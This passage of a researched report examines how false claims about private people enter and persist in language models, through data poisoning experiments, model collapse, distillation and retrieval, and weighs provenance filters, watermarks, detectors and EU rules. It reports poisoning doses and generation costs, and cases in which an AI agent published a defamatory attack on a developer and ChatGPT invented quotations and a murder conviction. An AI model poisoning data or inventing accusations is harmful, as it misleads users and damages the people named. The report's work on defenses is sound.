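True statements in the training data can reduce the effect of false ones. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained existing models on a mix of true and false statements about 52 well-known facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half the statements were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were false.

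These shares can't be compared with the 0.1% in the pretraining experiments, because the training text here contained only statements about the chosen facts. They compare false and true statements about the same fact, and the model usually gave the true version when it was much more common. The changes tended to be sudden. When every statement was false, a visible shift began after about 100,000 tokens. Every page that mentions Trask's supposed dismissal repeats the accusation, so the false share in her case is high, but the four short pages contain far fewer than 100,000 tokens.

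Adding true statements later can repair a model's direct answers without repairing its decisions. Tian and Rizoiu retrained some poisoned models on the correct capitals. In one version of the experiment, where false statements had originally replaced the true ones, the retrained models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But they led to the right city in only 10.8% of games, which is worse than picking a card at random. Models with the same retraining but no earlier poisoning led to the right city in 88.4% of games.

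Only 25 of 825 games ended with the false capital, so the old falsehood was not causing these decisions. The models had largely lost the ability to answer the yes-or-no questions, answering "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct. They did badly even when the true and false capitals were in the same group of four, where either one would have led to the same answer. The retraining strengthened the link between each country and its capital, which the direct test measures, but evidently did not restore the model's ability to use that link in another kind of question. Tian and Rizoiu don't establish what had changed inside the model.

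This result comes from three training runs on one small model family. When the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, as they usually would on the web, the retrained models still scored 82.7%. Retraining also harmed the decisions of some Llama and Gemma models that had never seen false statements. The result is a good reason to test a repaired model on more than the original question, but it does not show that corrections usually ruin a model.

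Leaving the false statements out of later training did not reduce false answers, which rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 after 2,048 further training steps on material about other countries. The biographies that Wei and colleagues inserted early did fade, but those models then trained on tens of billions of other tokens.

In the bushfire test, corrected text mostly kept the arrest story out of the answers, but half of them gave a wrong number of people charged, often 14 instead of 24. Putting the correct distinctions in the prompt worked better. None of the 12 answers to such prompts repeated the arrest story, even though they came from models trained on the false posts. A good correction may therefore help if a chatbot retrieves it, even before anyone retrains the model.

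A correction usually has to repeat the claim it denies, so training on it might teach the claim. Slocum and colleagues tested a version of this by putting warnings at the top of every false document. They used one warning that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, and another that also identified which parts were false. The warnings weakened the model's belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in plausible ones. When the researchers asked the model to judge such a document, it easily recognised from the warning that the contents were false.

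After the warning, however, each document presented the false fact as true. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a newspaper article explaining throughout why an accusation is wrong would backfire. It is more relevant to a page like MJ Rathbun's, which identified its author as an AI agent and then attacked Shambaugh at length. A model trained on that page may learn its claims even though the label lets human readers discount them.

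The form of a denial can matter a lot. In another test, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which they told it that the facts were false and instructed it to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the facts as true.

### What carries over to a little-known person

Converting the doses to tokens makes the experiments easier to compare with the amount of text that might exist about Trask.

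| Experiment | What the planted text changed | Planted tokens | Share of training text | Effect after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Completing a biography from most of its text | About 1,600 | 0.0000016% | Not tested |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | Telling a false story about arrests | 4,500 | 1.76% | Not tested |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | Gibberish after a trigger | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Not tested |
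| Graf and colleagues, largest model | Preferring one company to another | About 520,000 | 0.001% | 2.3 of 11.2 points left |
| Slocum and colleagues | Believing one false fact | 1–5 million | About half | Model already tuned |
| Zhang and colleagues | Taking sides in 100 comparisons | 100 million | 0.1% | Still measurable |

Suppose the agent's post about Trask and the three reworded versions are 400 tokens each. If all four reach the corpus, they add 1,600 tokens, about as many as the 16 copies of a biography. A model might then finish the accusation for someone who pasted in most of it, but it probably wouldn't mention the accusation to a parent who asked about her. Even finishing the accusation is less likely in a commercial model, because the posts would be a smaller share of its training data. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as in the smaller corpus that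 Wei and colleagues used.

Thirty reworded versions would come to 12,000 tokens, still far below the amounts that changed preferences in pretraining. The bushfire posts had an effect with less text, but only because they made up a much larger share of a short training run. A company could accidentally create similar conditions by fine-tuning a model on a small collection of local reviews, which would put Trask at much greater risk than training on a general web corpus would.

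In the experiments with companies and capitals, the planted text had to compete with plenty of accurate writing. A story about Trask would not, so the experiments may underestimate the risk to private people. But models also learn rarely mentioned facts poorly, which may reduce that risk. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could add accusations to some of the invented biographies, instruction-tune the models and ask them open questions about each person.

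An agent could easily write enough false text. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate the 40,000 documents they used for one false fact, and put the cost at $16 with a cheaper model. Getting thousands of those documents onto pages that pass a developer's filters would be much harder.

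## What happens when models train on the output of earlier models

Researchers wrote or commissioned the false text in the dose experiments. On the open web, a false claim written by an earlier model can also enter a corpus, and a series of models, each trained on the previous one's output, could then repeat it. Most studies of such series measure whether the models get worse. They provide much less evidence about what happens to a single false statement.

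### Rare cases disappear first

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described a decline they called model collapse. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then wrote the next 64 tokens after each block, and this output became the training text for the next generation. They continued to a ninth generation and ran the experiment five times.

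The models were scored on perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The first model scored 34 on real text. When later generations trained only on generated text, the score worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the score worsened only slightly. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about architecture, and the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails.

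The main cause is sampling. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, and a certain fact appears in one of every 2,000 sentences it writes. The sample will probably miss the fact, so the successor can't learn it. Common facts survive because they appear many times in every sample. Shumailov and colleagues also found that, as errors built up, later generations produced some text that the first model would never have written.

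When models train on the output of earlier models, later ones could lose rare information, such as Odile Trask's concert programme or an accusation that appears on only four web pages.

### Keeping the old data

The theory in the Nature paper assumes that each model trains only on the newest model's output, as a one-line *Author Correction* (2025) made clear. But older data remain on the web when a new model comes out. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when models train on the old data as well.

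They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million weights on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, then had each generation write a new set of stories of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, error on unseen stories rose with each generation. When the new stories joined all the earlier ones, error stayed level or fell. The larger training set was only part of the reason. Models trained on an equally large set of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly. (The "real" stories in this experiment were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

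Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear regression, which fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to noisy data. Earlier researchers had shown that if each generation's data replace the last, the error after *n* generations is

error = C × n, where C = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of input dimensions and T is the number of data points each generation adds. If the data accumulate, generation *i* supplies only 1/i of the total. Its noise therefore moves the fitted line 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error:

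error = C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error under replacement is 100 times the first model's, while the error under accumulation is less than twice the first model's.

Accumulation worked less well for images. A generator trained on celebrity faces still got slowly worse and seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

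### What counts as collapse

Some of the same researchers later found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). Some definitions concern average error, some the loss of rare data, and one the appearance of invented data. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because they counted only error that grows without limit.

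Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error, because real data will stay available. But they expect models to lose some rare data, though they cannot say how much or how fast. Researchers still disagree about what "collapse" means, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the term still has no general definition.

Recent results on how much generated text is safe also differ, but they can all be true. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% generated text can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that enough human data prevents collapse, but that small fixed shares do not seem to be enough and the amount needed is unknown. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reports that a model can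 train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if that other model learned only from stable sources. The proofs concern different kinds of model and different arrangements of data, and a model that has stopped improving has not necessarily got worse.

None of these measures shows what happens to an accusation against one person. Average error covers all the text in a test set, so a wrong sentence about a piano tuner would not visibly change it. The definition based on invented data comes closer, but it doesn't fit a false claim that was on the web from the start, because a model that repeats the claim is reproducing its training data accurately. By most of these measures, a model that no longer reproduced the accusation would count as very slightly worse.

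### A toy example

This invented example is much simpler than real training. Suppose 100 documents describe how Trask left a school. Ninety correctly say she resigned, and ten falsely say the school dismissed her. In each generation, models write 100 new documents, and each copies its version of events from one earlier document picked at random.

Suppose first that the new documents replace the old ones. Each new document has a 10% chance of being false, so the expected number of false documents is ten, but by chance there might be seven or 13. The next generation starts from that number, so the false share changes randomly from one generation to the next. If it reaches zero or 100%, only one version is left to copy and the share can't change again. This happens eventually, because every generation has some chance of copying only one version.

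Each document copies one from the previous generation, so we can trace it back to one of the original 100. After enough generations, all 100 documents descend from the same original. Each original is equally likely to be that ancestor, and ten of them are false, so the chance that every document ends up with the false version is 10%. Shumailov and colleagues give the general rule that a version's chance of replacing all others equals its starting share.

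Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected wait for total collapse is proportional to the number of documents multiplied by their entropy, a measure of how evenly mixed the versions are. For the whole web, they conclude that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) likewise found that forgetting is slow in simple cases with many samples. For a single claim, however, the relevant number is how many documents discuss that claim. The wait averages about 65 generations with 100 documents, but only about four generations with four documents, one of them false.

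Now suppose that the documents accumulate. The original 100 stay, and each generation adds 100 copies drawn from the whole pile.

1. In a batch of 100 copies from a pile that is 10% false, the false share has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points.
2. The first new batch makes up half of the pile, so it typically moves the overall share by 1.5 points. The second makes up a third and moves it by 1 point, and the third makes up a quarter and moves it by 0.75.
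3. These shifts are uncorrelated, so their squares add up: 3² × (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = 9 × 0.645 = 5.8. The square root is 2.4.

The false share therefore stays near 10% however many generations follow, with a standard deviation of at most about 2.4 points. This is an upper limit because the first step uses a share of exactly 10%, and the average variance of a batch gets smaller once the share can vary. Apart from a missing first term, the sum is the one that limits the error in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof.

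Keeping the old data protects a model's average quality but also preserves the false claim. Replacing that data would erase the claim nine times out of ten.

True and false documents are rarely copied at equal rates, though. An accusation is more striking than a resignation, so writers may copy it more often. If each false document is *w* times as likely to be copied as a true one, replacement multiplies the odds of the false version by *w* in every generation. The table shows the share of false documents after ten generations, ignoring chance.

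| How often the false version is copied | New documents replace old | Documents accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| As often as the true one | 10% | 10% |
| 1.1 times as often | 22% | 12% |
| Twice as often | 99% | 35% |

Under replacement, even the 10% advantage raises the false version's chance of eventually becoming the only one left from 10% to about 85%, by a standard approximation from population genetics. Accumulation slows the rise but no longer stops it, and the 2.4-point limit does not apply.

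The example also assumes that models repeat each version in proportion to how often they have seen it. A model that always gave the most common version would drop the accusation immediately if it made up 10% of the versions the model had seen, and repeat it every time if it made up 60%. Such a model would be bad for someone like Trask, because every page that says how she left might be a copy of the accusation.

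### Better on average, and more often out of date

In tests with real models, Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, found that 5% of rare words survived ten generations when each generation passed on only the half of its output that it rated most probable, compared with 57% when it passed on a random half. Selecting typical text therefore makes any minority version of a claim less likely to survive, whether it is true or false. In a simpler word-counting model, a filter that selected for rare words preserved more of them but also kept the errors around them.

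Le's most relevant experiment tracked which of 50 cities each of 2,000 fictional people lived in, as some of them moved between generations of models. Copies of OPT-125m trained on a mixture of new text, which gave the current cities, and the previous model's output. In one version, half the text was new, each person had a 20% chance of moving per generation, and each model started from its predecessor's weights. These models named the current city for 59% of people, compared with 52% for models trained only on new text. But they also named a former city for 12% of people, while the models trained only on new text did so for no more than 3%.

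This is good evidence that a model can be better on average and still repeat more statements that the newest sources contradict. An old address was once true, unlike the accusation against Trask, but it resembles a retracted claim in that the new text is right and earlier copies are wrong. Most of the outdated answers came from the inherited weights. When each generation started again from Meta's original model, only 4% of answers were outdated, although accuracy fell to 27%. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading developer that had trained each new model from its predecessor's weights, so Le's 12% probably overstates the problem for large commercial models.

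### Claims that models retell

Models also pass claims on without any training, when one model summarises what another wrote. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash retell a short invented news article about library repairs. Each chain had 100 retellings, and each prompt told the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran the chain 100 times and tracked 26 details.

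About nine details survived on average, and most of the losses came in the first 20 retellings. The name of the city always survived. Hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one retelling, and quotations and percentages did not last much longer. An accusation such as "one parent thinks the school may have let her go" could therefore lose the hedging and the source almost at once, while the rest of the claim remained.

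However, the chains made the most confident texts less assertive. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absurdly confident. After 100 retellings, all ten had settled near 4.4 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. Emotional language also faded, especially moral anger. This is evidence against Krueger and Osler's prediction that gossip between chatbots grows wilder, at least when this model does the retelling. But human readers found the retold texts more credible than the originals, so this may be little comfort to the subject of a false claim.

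How much a claim changes as models pass it on depends heavily on their instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which 15 agents had passed on a rumour faithfully, and found that the message changed much faster when the agents were no longer told to be accurate. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortion built up over repeated translation, and that tighter prompts and less random word choice reduced it. Developers therefore have some control over this, but models that pass claims on accurately would also preserve false ones.

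*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) examines what happens when models' articles become source material for more articles. Four models wrote short news articles about 12 facts over five rounds, using material that gave three false accounts for every true one. The models also received either articles from the previous round or, in the other condition, more of the original material.

In the last round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when earlier articles were recycled, compared with 85 when they were not. But fewer articles endorsed it, 14 compared with 22. The models more often reported the claim as something others were saying, as in "Most community posts place the event in Houston", when the event was in Washington. Six of the seven extra articles came from one model, Kimi-K2.6, so the increase may reflect that model's behavior more than a general effect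 of recycling. The high totals in both conditions are also unsurprising because three-quarters of the conflicting accounts are false. The shift in wording matters more for Trask, because an article saying that some parents accuse her of keeping deposits gives the next writer the whole accusation without endorsing it.

### From teacher to student

Developers often train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", a method called distillation. False claims can reach a new model more directly this way than through the web, because the developer chooses the teacher's text as training data and no crawler has to find it. The imaginary Dr Elena Rodriguez passed from Claude's writing into other models through distillation.

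*Distilling Directional Verification* (Seo and Lim, 2026) measured how reliably student models repeat a teacher model's mistakes about real people. The teachers had to pick a named parent's child from a list, which models often do badly even when they can name the parent of a given child. Under one scoring method, the teachers picked Diego Luna as Susana Dosamantes's child, although her recorded child is Paulina Rubio. With the least accurate method, 54% of the teachers' picks were right.

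The students still gave the teachers' pick for about 98% of the questions when the researchers matched each answer to the closest name on the list, and for 80% without that matching. The students had trained on the same questions, so the result shows how well students retain answers they were trained on directly. It doesn't show that a student would pick up a claim the teacher mentioned once in passing.

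Another form of distillation seems less likely to pass on a specific falsehood. The student writes its own text, and the teacher's probabilities for each word are used to correct it. *ErrOPD* (2026) trained a teacher to put a made-up item code at one point in a list, which it did in 18.5% of its samples. In a short training run, the student learned to depart from the real code there but did not learn the made-up one. The student could receive corrections for the later characters of the made-up code only after it had started to write a wrong code.

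*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation disproportionately passes on a teacher model's wrong behaviour, and that this effect grows as training relies more heavily on the teacher. A student model's ability to recognise machine-written text may not protect it. The Llama model that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents rated most of them as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

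The accusation against Trask can pass to a student only if the teacher writes about her. A teacher is unlikely to mention her when answering general questions about science or programming. The risk is higher if a developer has the teacher summarise local reviews or rewrite web pages, because that text may contain the accusation.

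## Filtering training data and search results by origin

The surest way to stop a model from learning a false claim is to keep the claim out of its training text. But nobody can check every sentence in billions of documents, so most proposed filters select text by its origin: which part of a page it came from, when it appeared, who published it or whether a machine wrote it.

The Shambaugh affair is a good test of these filters because it involved two false claims that AI produced and that appeared within days of each other. MJ Rathbun posted its attack on its own website, and Ars Technica printed quotations that ChatGPT had invented. A filter based on origin has a fair chance of stopping the attack, but it will usually let the quotations through because they appeared under human bylines on a respected site.

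### Comments, open pages and snapshots

Graf and colleagues finish their study of planted comments with three suggestions for developers, without reporting a test of any of them.

One option is to have the extraction software separate reader comments from a page's main text, then delete the comments or filter them more strictly. This would be fairly easy, since most comment systems leave recognisable code in the page. But it would also remove useful text that readers write, such as answers to technical questions and corrections of the article above. If Odile Trask denied the accusation in a comment under the trade directory's entry, the software would delete her denial and keep the accusation, because the accusation is in the main text.

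A developer could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Graf and colleagues counted these as less than 1% of pages, although they call them a significant fraction of the crawlable web. Training on them less often would therefore lose little text, but it would not protect much against false claims, especially since an agent can often open an account on sites that require one.

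The third suggestion is to compare snapshots of a page from different crawls and treat the page as riskier if new comments have appeared. The developer would have to keep and match old crawls, and any busy forum would always look suspicious. The comparison would also miss a false comment that was already in the first snapshot.

None of the three would stop either test claim. Rathbun's attack was the main text of a page on a site that strangers couldn't post to, and the quotations were in the body of a news story.

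Website owners can also tighten their comment settings. WordPress, the most common publishing software, ran on 85.2% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found. They tested three automated posting methods on private copies of WordPress, where the default settings allowed anonymous comments, and all three worked. A stricter default could protect many new sites, though it would also put off some honest commenters.

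### Watermarks in generated text

Machine-written text is simplest to identify when it is labeled as such. Rathbun's site identified its author as an AI agent, so a keyword search could have excluded it. But this kind of filter misses AI-written pages that have no such label.

A watermark is harder to leave out by accident. It is a statistical pattern that the AI company builds into a model's choice of words. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, with a new split for each word. The model slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green words.

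Suppose that half the tokens in human text are green and the watermark raises the share to 65%. A human passage of 200 tokens will have about 100 green ones, give or take 7, while a watermarked passage will have about 130. Fewer than one human passage in 50,000 would reach that number by chance. A passage of 50 tokens is too short to be sure, because the watermark raises the expected count only from 25 to about 33, and one human passage in 60 would score that high.

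Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking AI content must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, but not shorter text, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Rathbun's attack was long enough to carry a watermark. The quotations in Ars Technica were too short, so they would have passed a filter that checks for watermarks even if every AI company had followed the code.

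Watermarks also disappear when somebody rewords the text. A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can often turn the watermark off. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. They would need to check for watermarks before rewriting, because rewriting could erase an existing watermark or add a new one to text that a human wrote.

Logging might work better for short passages. The AI company keeps a record of everything its model writes and compares a disputed passage with that record. The law firm PLMJ reports that the code describes logging as better suited to text than to images, but not sufficient by itself. OpenAI's logs could presumably have shown that the words attributed to Shambaugh came from ChatGPT. Rewording would again make a match harder to find, and the company would have to store many private conversations.

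### Signed records

C2PA is a standard for attaching a record to a file that shows who made the file and how it has changed. The maker signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check whether anyone has altered the file or its record since.

Metadata that records origin suits photographs better than prose. Free-form text cannot carry it, as Freshfields notes, so a copied paragraph loses the record of its origin. People can also strip the metadata from images, according to IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news media. A developer would have to check signatures before extracting text from a page, because extraction keeps only the words.

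A publisher could sign a whole web page, but the signature would prove only who published it. If Ars Technica had signed its story, the signature would have been valid, and a filter that trusted signed pages would have given the invented quotations extra weight. Rathbun's post and the school newsletter that thanked Trask would probably both have been unsigned, so the filter would have treated them the same way.

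### What the law now requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text so that software can recognise it. Systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older ones had until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Companies need not go back and mark content that was circulating before August, according to Cobalt, another law firm. Rathbun's attack, from February, would therefore have needed no mark.

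In guidelines from July, the European Commission (2026) confirmed that the duty covers text that agents produce for people to read, but not messages that only machines see. Moltbook's posts are public, so they probably need marks even though agents write them for one another.

Very short outputs, such as single words and captions, are exempt from marking, so an addition like "and Joe Streater" presumably is too. AI translations are also exempt, because the Commission treats them as standard editing. An agent's provider would have to mark an English paraphrase of the accusation against Trask, but not a German translation of it.

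The mark also contains much less information than a provenance record. The Commission's guidelines cover how a text was made, not who was behind it, and companies do not have to record the chain of sources and changes. A mark on the accusation against Trask would show that AI wrote it, but not which agent wrote it, for whom or on what evidence. The mark would not affect whether the accusation was lawful.

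Companies that sign the code must give the public a way to check for their marks, normally free of charge. By 2 February 2027 these tools must work together, so that people don't have to try each company's detector. The code is voluntary, but CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* reports that the Commission and the European AI Board accept it as a way to show compliance.

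The main gap for training is that the marking duty, which falls on companies whose systems write text, does not require developers to look for marks when they build a corpus. The Commission encourages search engines and platforms to preserve the marks, but this does not oblige them to filter marked text.

A separate rule requires organisations that use AI to publish text on matters of public interest to label it visibly, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Commission says the review must include fact-checking, not just a quick check for spelling and grammar. A dispute over one piano tuner's deposits may not count as a matter of public interest. The Act also excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and this exclusion might cover whoever ran Rathbun.

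Edwards did not check the quotations against Shambaugh's blog, so the Ars Technica story would seem to fail the test for human review. But Edwards thought they were Shambaugh's own words, and so would not have known to label them as AI-generated. The code requires publishers to document their review procedures but not each review, so there might be no record of whether anyone had checked a particular quotation.

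Other laws require developers to describe their training data. The AI Act makes companies that offer general-purpose models publish a summary, including the web domains they scraped most heavily. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a description of their training datasets. Trask could learn from these descriptions that a company had trained on web pages, but not whether a particular page about her was among them.

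### Detecting AI text by its style

Anyone building a corpus could run an AI-text detector without help from the company whose model wrote the text, because detectors look for typical features of AI writing. The results can be estimated from the error rates that Visokay and colleagues report.

The AI-text detector Open Pangram caught 72% of the fully AI-written English passages in a standard test set. It also wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022. At that rate, a developer who discarded every flagged page would lose about 4,500 of every 100,000 human-written English-only pages.

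1. By Visokay and colleagues' estimate for August 2026, AI wrote or edited text on 32.8% of these pages. That makes 32,800 AI pages and 67,200 human ones.
2. The detector discards 72% of the AI pages, or 23,616, and 4.5% of the human pages, or 3,024.
3. This leaves 9,184 AI pages and 64,176 human pages, so the AI share falls from 32.8% to 12.5%.

About one in nine discarded pages was written by a human. Two other cases show that the result depends heavily on the detector and the kind of page.

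| Per 100,000 pages | Open Pangram, English-only | Open Pangram, bilingual | Pangram 4, English-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share before filtering | 32.8% | 20.2% | 32.8% |
| Detection rate | 72% | 72% | 87% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.5% | 28.5% | 0.01% |
| Human pages lost | 3,024 | 22,743 | 7 |
| AI pages left | 9,184 | 5,656 | 4,264 |
| AI share after filtering | 12.5% | 9.0% | 6.0% |

On pages in English and at least one other language, the filter discards more human-written pages than AI-written ones. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, does far better. It flagged 2 of 20,100 pages in various languages from before 2022, and the overlap between the two detectors' results implies that it caught about 87% of the same test set.

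The figures in all three columns are rough. The AI shares include human writing that a chatbot edited, while the detection rates are for passages written entirely by AI. The test passages also came mostly from models of around 2023. Text from newer models may be harder to detect, as *DeGenTWeb* found.

Checking a whole training set takes a manageable amount of computing. Open Pangram processed about 30 pages a second. At that speed, one copy would need about ten years to check the 9.7 billion documents left after Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates, but a thousand copies could finish in under four days. Pangram 4 charges by the word, and Visokay and colleagues ran it only on a sample to save money.

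A detector would probably have caught Rathbun's attack but not the Ars Technica story, since people wrote nearly all of that.

Copying weakens this filter as well. Suppose AI wrote both the post about Trask and the three reworded versions. If a detector has a 72% chance of catching each of the four texts independently, there is a 73% chance that at least one gets through. If it has an 87% chance of catching each, there is still a 43% chance that at least one gets through. Detectors tend to miss similar texts together, which would lower both the 73% and 43% figures. If people did the rewording, the detector should let nearly all of their versions through.

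### True text that detectors throw away

Published tests can make detectors look better than they are. In *Synthetic Sources? (2026)*, two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human writing would still classify all 200 human texts correctly about one time in 20. The same detector would discard about 1,000 of the 67,200 human pages in the example.

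Detectors are less reliable on text that AI has only lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity (2026)* tested academic abstracts that AI had only polished. Pangram flagged 64% of those first published between 2013 and 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Detectors caught fewer than 4% of fully rewritten abstracts after they had been run through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text.

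A filter like this could easily harm Trask more than her accuser. If she asked a chatbot to tidy the grammar of a true statement about why she left the school, the detector might discard her statement but keep an accusation that had been disguised to avoid detection.

Developers can partly choose whether to count polished text as AI writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized (2026)* found that GPTZero and Pangram very rarely wrongly labelled essays from before ChatGPT as AI. But GPTZero's false alarms rose roughly tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and lower-confidence verdicts. A developer who wants to catch more AI text will therefore lose more human text, often by people who write in a second language and use AI to correct their mistakes.

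Detectors can also fail badly in less common languages. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused? (2026)*, the detector Fakespot flagged 9 of 33 sound, human-written Kazakh passages as AI-generated, and another detector, TMR, flagged 28. The sample is small, but an error rate this high makes TMR useless for filtering Kazakh text. The web also has much less Kazakh than English text to replace what TMR would discard.

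False alarms also tend to cluster on certain websites. Visokay and colleagues suspect that page templates cause them. If a school's website used such a template, a filter could remove every newsletter the school had published there.

A detector's result can also become an accusation against a writer. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues had seen no conclusive finding when they wrote about the case.

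### Using only text from before chatbots

A developer could avoid most AI text by training only on pages that Common Crawl collected before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. This would exclude both test claims, which none of the other filters does. The developer would not need a detector, and the old crawls are still available.

The relevant date for filtering is the crawl date rather than the date on the page, because anyone can put a false date on a document, as the backdated papers on Zenodo showed.

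The drawback is that the model has no information about later events, laws or medical discoveries, including the attack on Shambaugh and his reply. Most companies would probably make up for this by letting the model search the web, and it could then retrieve the pages that the developer had kept out of training.

Old text also contains many human errors. A corpus free of AI text would still contain the accusation against Joe Streater and the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy".

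Developers could compromise by using old text for most subjects and adding new text only from publishers they trust. That would keep the model more up to date, but its training data would again include the Ars Technica story.

### Ranking sources at retrieval

Search engines and chatbot companies can also favour reputable websites when they choose which pages to give a model. This is easy to add, since search engines already rank pages, and it can take effect without retraining the model. Rathbun's new website would rank below almost any news report about the attack.

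But ranking only helps if there is a better page to rank above the false one. All four pages that mention how Trask left the school repeat the accusation, so the top result will repeat it no matter how they are ranked. If a local newspaper copies the accusation, there is good reason to give it more weight.

Many sites also have no reputation to measure. A small town's trade directory is almost certainly not on Wikipedia's list of rated sources, so the system would have to guess its reliability from signs such as links from other sites.

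Filtering by those signs puts ordinary people at a disadvantage. AI text is most common on the least-linked sites, but Visokay and colleagues estimate that people wrote nearly three-quarters of the pages there. These sites account for about two-fifths of all the pages in the study and may hold the only true information about someone like Trask. A developer or search company that dropped them all would lose that information but keep an agent's post on a long-established review site.

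### Filters for claims about people

Most of the privacy filters that developers describe weren't designed to catch false claims. FineWeb's developers, for instance, replaced email addresses and some IP addresses, which are easy to find because they have a fixed form. Accusations don't, so a filter like this would remove Trask's email address but leave the story about the deposits intact.

OpenAI said in 2023 that it removed personal information from training data where feasible and trained its models to refuse requests for private people's personal information. This may stop a chatbot from giving out Trask's home address. Whether it would stop the chatbot from answering a parent who asks if she is a reliable tuner is less clear, because her work is public. The developers of Apertus came closer to the problem when they tried to make their model invent scandals about private people, but they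 were testing the finished model's answers rather than filtering what it learned from.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a training filter that detects unsupported accusations against named people, whoever wrote them. In principle, a developer could use a small model to check whether each document accuses a named person of wrongdoing and whether it cites evidence, such as a court record. The developer could then leave out accusations that cite no evidence if the accused person appears in very few other documents.

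This filter would have a good chance of stopping all four versions of the story about Trask, because it would apply whether or not AI wrote them. It might also have stopped many of the articles that named Streater. But running a model over billions of documents would be expensive, and the filter would make serious mistakes. People who report abuse by an employer or a landlord often have no court record to cite, so the filter would treat their true accounts like the lie about Trask, which would benefit businesses with something to hide.

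A cautious developer could instead apply the same test when the chatbot retrieves pages. The chatbot could still find the page, but would have to either leave out the accusation or tell the user that the accusation rests on one unsupported source. This would be easier to reverse than filtering the training data if the accusation turned out to be true. The system would still need to detect that the directory and the review sites had copied the agent's post, or it would count four sources instead of one.

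Even a filter for accusations would miss the quotations in Ars Technica, which contained no accusation against Shambaugh and were false only because he had not written them. The story named his blog as its source, so a program could catch this kind of error by searching the blog for the quoted words and flagging the story if they were missing. The check would be easy to run and fairly reliable, except that Shambaugh's blog blocks AI scrapers, so a developer's program might not be able to read it.

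## Getting a false claim out of a model

Filters come too late for someone a chatbot already describes falsely. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons. It is hard to say what removing that claim would mean, because it probably never came from a web page.

### The invented murder conviction

noyb (2025), a privacy group in Vienna, reproduced the answer in a complaint it filed on Holmen's behalf. According to ChatGPT, the bodies of two boys aged 7 and 10 turned up in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. A court supposedly convicted Holmen, their father, of murdering them and trying to murder his third son, and gave him 21 years in prison, the maximum in Norway. In reality, nobody has ever accused him of a crime.

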